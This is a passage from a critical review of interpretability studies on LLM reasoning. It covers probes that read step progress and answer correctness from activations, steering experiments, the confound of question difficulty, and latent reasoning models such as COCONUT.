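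A point on such a path could encode how far along the solution is (progress), whether the answer will be right (correctness), or which answer the model is heading for (a represented target). Of these, only the represented target must differ between two correct solutions with different answers.

### A region for each step

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Instruct version, and R1-Distill, which learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. The models solved grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and began each step with a label such as "Step 3:". The researchers recorded the activation at the token just before each label and just before the marker that introduces the final answer.

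Linear probes could tell the steps apart. Step 1 was easy to identify at every layer, as expected, since it comes straight after the prompt. For Step 5, accuracy was 58% to 77% at the first layer, depending on the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version of the model usually scored above 90% on the others, so the base model already has these regions before any reasoning training.

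The end of reasoning also has its own region. In R1-Distill, a probe identified it with over 99% accuracy at the first layer, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in Instruct. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes the model converge on this region earlier. But activations at the first layer mostly reflect the current token, so the higher accuracy may just come from more uniform formatting before R1-Distill's answers.

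This is a signal of progress. The probes also worked on solutions without step labels, where the model doesn't have to keep count to write "Step 4". Their accuracy there was at least 84% at the best layer, compared with an average of 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. A step number measures only how much reasoning has come before. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes predicted which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached, which also depends on how much is left. They performed worse on longer texts.

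Sun and colleagues shortened the model's reasoning by pushing its activations toward the end region, and lengthened it by pushing them away. Mild pushes changed accuracy by only about one point, but strong ones made the model repeat itself.

### Where right and wrong solutions separate

Sun and colleagues then measured the distance between successive points in the last layer of the Instruct model. Between Steps 1 and 2, the average distance was nearly the same for solutions that ended in the right answer (170.1) and those that didn't (169.8). Between the last step and the answer marker, it was larger for the right solutions (115.0) than for the wrong ones (101.6).

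A classifier that used the late part of the path predicted whether the answer would be right, with an average AUC of 0.83 across layers. A classifier that used only the early steps averaged 0.63, and one that used only the number of steps reached about 0.65.

The path seems to add little information beyond its endpoint, although Sun and colleagues argue otherwise. The late features include the activation just before the answer marker, when the reasoning is already over, and this endpoint alone averaged 0.81. When Sun and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the endpoint reached 0.859 at its best layer and the late path reached 0.853.

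The correctness signal also generalizes less well than the progress signal. The step probes worked well on other datasets, while the correctness classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder maths problems and to 0.60 on free-form GSM8K solutions. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how much activations change from token to token. This measure separated right from wrong solutions near the end in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, but the gap stayed small in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version in which Sun and colleagues found their late divergence.

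### Steering toward an "ideal" path

Sun and colleagues also tried to put straying solutions back on course. They compressed the activations to 128 dimensions and averaged them over correct solutions, separately for each step. These averages, $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, form their ideal path. When the model solves a new problem, the method compares its compressed activation $z_j$ before step $j$ with the average for that step:

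$$\delta_j = \|z_j-\mu_j\|.$$

If this distance or the running total of distances gets too large, the method moves the activation toward $\mu_j$. It can do so several times in one solution.

Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 six-step and 65 seven-step problems, which would make the gains 13 and 5 more correct answers. At least 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

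The researchers supplied both the ideal path and the correction, so this isn't evidence that the model notices when it strays or that it returns to the path by itself. The ideal path also can't be a target, because each $\mu_j$ averages over problems with different answers. Comparing right and wrong solutions can't show self-correction either, since a solution that went astray and recovered would count as right.

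The same team also found that solutions are hard to repair, even after the classifier detects that they will probably fail. Inserting "Wait, let me double check." before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. When they inserted it only where the classifier predicted a wrong answer, about 12% of problems, accuracy still fell by 0.7 points. The best insertion was another step label, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier had flagged, but made 14 correct solutions wrong.

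### Hard questions or bad solutions

A probe may predict success by recognising an easy question, without detecting anything about the solution. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem after only four tokens of reasoning, with an AUC of 0.84. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% and 32.1% of them. That is about 638 right and 112 wrong answers on the easy problems, and 241 right and 509 wrong on the hard ones. A predictor that knew only which group a problem belonged to would score

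$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{638}{879}+\frac{509}{621}\right)\approx 0.77.$$

The first fraction is the share of right answers that came from easy problems, and the second is the share of wrong answers that came from hard ones. Difficulty could therefore account for most of the result. The probe's AUC was 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones, but difficulty still varied within each group.

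David also limited the model to 512 tokens, and 566 solutions reached the limit. If unfinished answers counted as wrong, the probe may have partly predicted which problems need long solutions. David suggests that the model often recognises that it is failing but lacks a "corrective policy" to act on this. The study can't establish that because it included no intervention. Also, after four tokens the model has produced hardly any reasoning that it could recognise as failing.

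He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, controlled for differences between questions by sampling 32 solutions to each. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a probe to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones using activations 15% of the way through the reasoning. On three benchmarks, the probe's average AUC was 0.66 to 0.72 across different questions, but 0.51 to 0.55, barely better than chance, when it compared solutions to the same question. The exception was R1-Distill on GSM8K, where the AUC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

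Results from forcing the models to answer early support the explanation based on difficulty. For two of the models, a predictor of success already did well early in the reasoning, even though these models almost never gave the right answer when forced to stop there. The predictor therefore can't have relied on an answer that the models were ready to give.

He and colleagues did find a signal of correctness near the end of the reasoning, even when comparing solutions to the same question. "Step 2" may be preparation in one solution and the main calculation in another, so they aligned solutions by relative position. They then trained probes on pairs of right and wrong solutions to each question. In the final phase, the probes reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.94, depending on the model and benchmark.

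Steering along the directions found for each phase raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. The percentages fit a sample of 150 questions, so the net gain would be eight correct answers. Steering in the first phase alone reached 83.3%, while steering in either of the last two phases did not change accuracy. Correctness was easiest to read in those two phases, perhaps because by then the model had written what it needed for its answer.

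### ChainSearch, a puzzle with a stated target

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that would make reasoning more accurate. In their task, ChainSearch, a model must build a target number from six given numbers using ordinary arithmetic. The model writes out its search, including any return to an earlier state. They trained a transformer from scratch with 3 million parameters, small enough that they could look for the direction very thoroughly. The model solved 71% of new puzzles.

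In one training example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The search first tries $6\times75=450$, then goes back and finds

$$10\times50=500,\qquad 500-75=425.$$

The researchers labelled each state by whether the model could still reach the target without going back. The target of 425 can still be reached from 450, which the paper presents as a dead end, because the remaining numbers allow $450-50\div(3-10\div10)=425$. If the labels contain similar mistakes, the results for reachability are less reliable. The results for the final answer don't depend on these labels.

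Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then built steering directions in three ways: from the probe's weights, from the difference between average activations in right and wrong solutions, and by training a vector directly to make a correct answer more likely.

None of these consistently improved the model's answers. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, the difference of averages corrected five answers and spoiled four. In others, the trained vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The directions did change how long the model searched and how often it went back.

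These results don't directly contradict the gains in the larger models, which were small and came from different tasks. A push that makes a language model slightly more careful might help with word problems, but in ChainSearch the model has to choose particular numbers, and a direction shared by all puzzles can't indicate which ones. Every puzzle states its target, so the task would suit a search for a target representation, but Nwadike and colleagues looked only for a representation of correctness.

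### A direction for each question

Grouping solutions by the answer they reach could reveal a target more directly. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026), paths to different solutions started close together, spread apart gradually and finished at distinct points. The paths therefore carry some information about which solution the model is reaching, but this could come from what the model has written so far. A target chosen early should separate the paths from near the start rather than gradually.

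In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question. They had the model reason in writing and saved its activation at every token. Then they gave it the same question, told it to answer directly, and replaced the last activation of that prompt with each saved one in turn. A saved state counted as recovering if the model then answered correctly, and as failed if it didn't. About 17% of states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

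With $c^+$ for the average recovering state and $c^-$ for the average failed one, the question's task-solving direction is

$$d \propto c^+ - \tfrac12c^-.$$

The researchers rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along $d$, keeping its norm the same, and let the model answer. They tested 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy |
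|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no steering | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning, no steering | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, answering it took about 19 tokens, compared with roughly 200 to 250 for written reasoning. Using the average direction for a task didn't help, even on the questions included in the average, so whatever helps is specific to the question.

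These directions are therefore closer to a target than a general correctness signal is, but the researchers used the right answer to build them. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, any state that makes the model write "yes" counts as recovering, whether or not the model had worked out the answer. On true-or-false logic expressions, steering toward the failed average left Llama with 7% accuracy, while guessing would give about 50%. Some of its outputs may have contained no readable answer, which also counted as wrong, but such a low score still suggests that many failed states push the model toward the wrong answer.

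The directions don't always seem to contain a finished answer. On GSM8K, Llama often wrote a short calculation, such as "$21 + $50 = $71", and used 39 tokens on average. The directions may therefore start a computation as well as favour an answer.

The results show that the model can reach the right answer quickly from some activations, but not that it moves toward them during ordinary reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, which would have removed the need to know the answer, but this didn't improve accuracy.

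### Paths without written steps

COCONUT trains models to reason without text by feeding the model's last activation back in as its next input, so each "thought" is a point on the path. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained GPT-2 this way to solve GSM8K problems, using six thoughts per problem.

The paths of right and wrong solutions had almost the same shape. Points lay an average of 19.8 units from the centre of the path for right solutions and 19.4 for wrong ones, and the paths bent by a total of 9.32 and 9.38 radians, respectively. In a two-dimensional plot, the thoughts from right and wrong solutions were completely mixed.

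The researchers also generated up to 32 solutions per problem and trained reward models to pick the best. With 16 solutions, at least one was right on 42.6% of problems, but the best reward model raised accuracy only from 31.1% to 33.4%. A different reward model, trained to classify complete solutions, correctly classified 76% of the right ones and 73% of the wrong ones. Problem difficulty could explain why classification worked better than selection. A reward model that detects easy problems will classify many solutions correctly, but that won't help it choose between solutions to the same problem.

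The thoughts do contribute to the answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced all of them with noise, the share of problems with at least one right answer in five attempts fell from 39.2% to 12.6%. They analyzed only correctness, so it remains open whether the thoughts represent particular answers. The models in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* did hold readable answers, and when they changed their answer, they ended on the correct one 52% of the time.

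### A direction that makes a model backtrack

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes R1-Distill turn back and correct its reasoning. They averaged activations at positions 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting direction at layer 10 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often.

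The direction also exists in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When Ward and colleagues computed it from the base model's activations on the same texts, it steered R1-Distill about as well as the direction computed from R1-Distill's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither made the base model backtrack, so reasoning training seems to have given an existing representation a new use. Under the logit lens, the base model's direction doesn't directly promote words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

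The direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together.

The direction makes the model change course, but the experiment doesn't link it to progress, correctness or a particular answer. The researchers counted backtracking words and didn't measure whether the answers improved. They also noticed that random noise made the model write "Wait" more often, though by less than their direction did, and that the text seemed to stay coherent. The model may have been reacting to the disturbance itself, but they left that question for later work.
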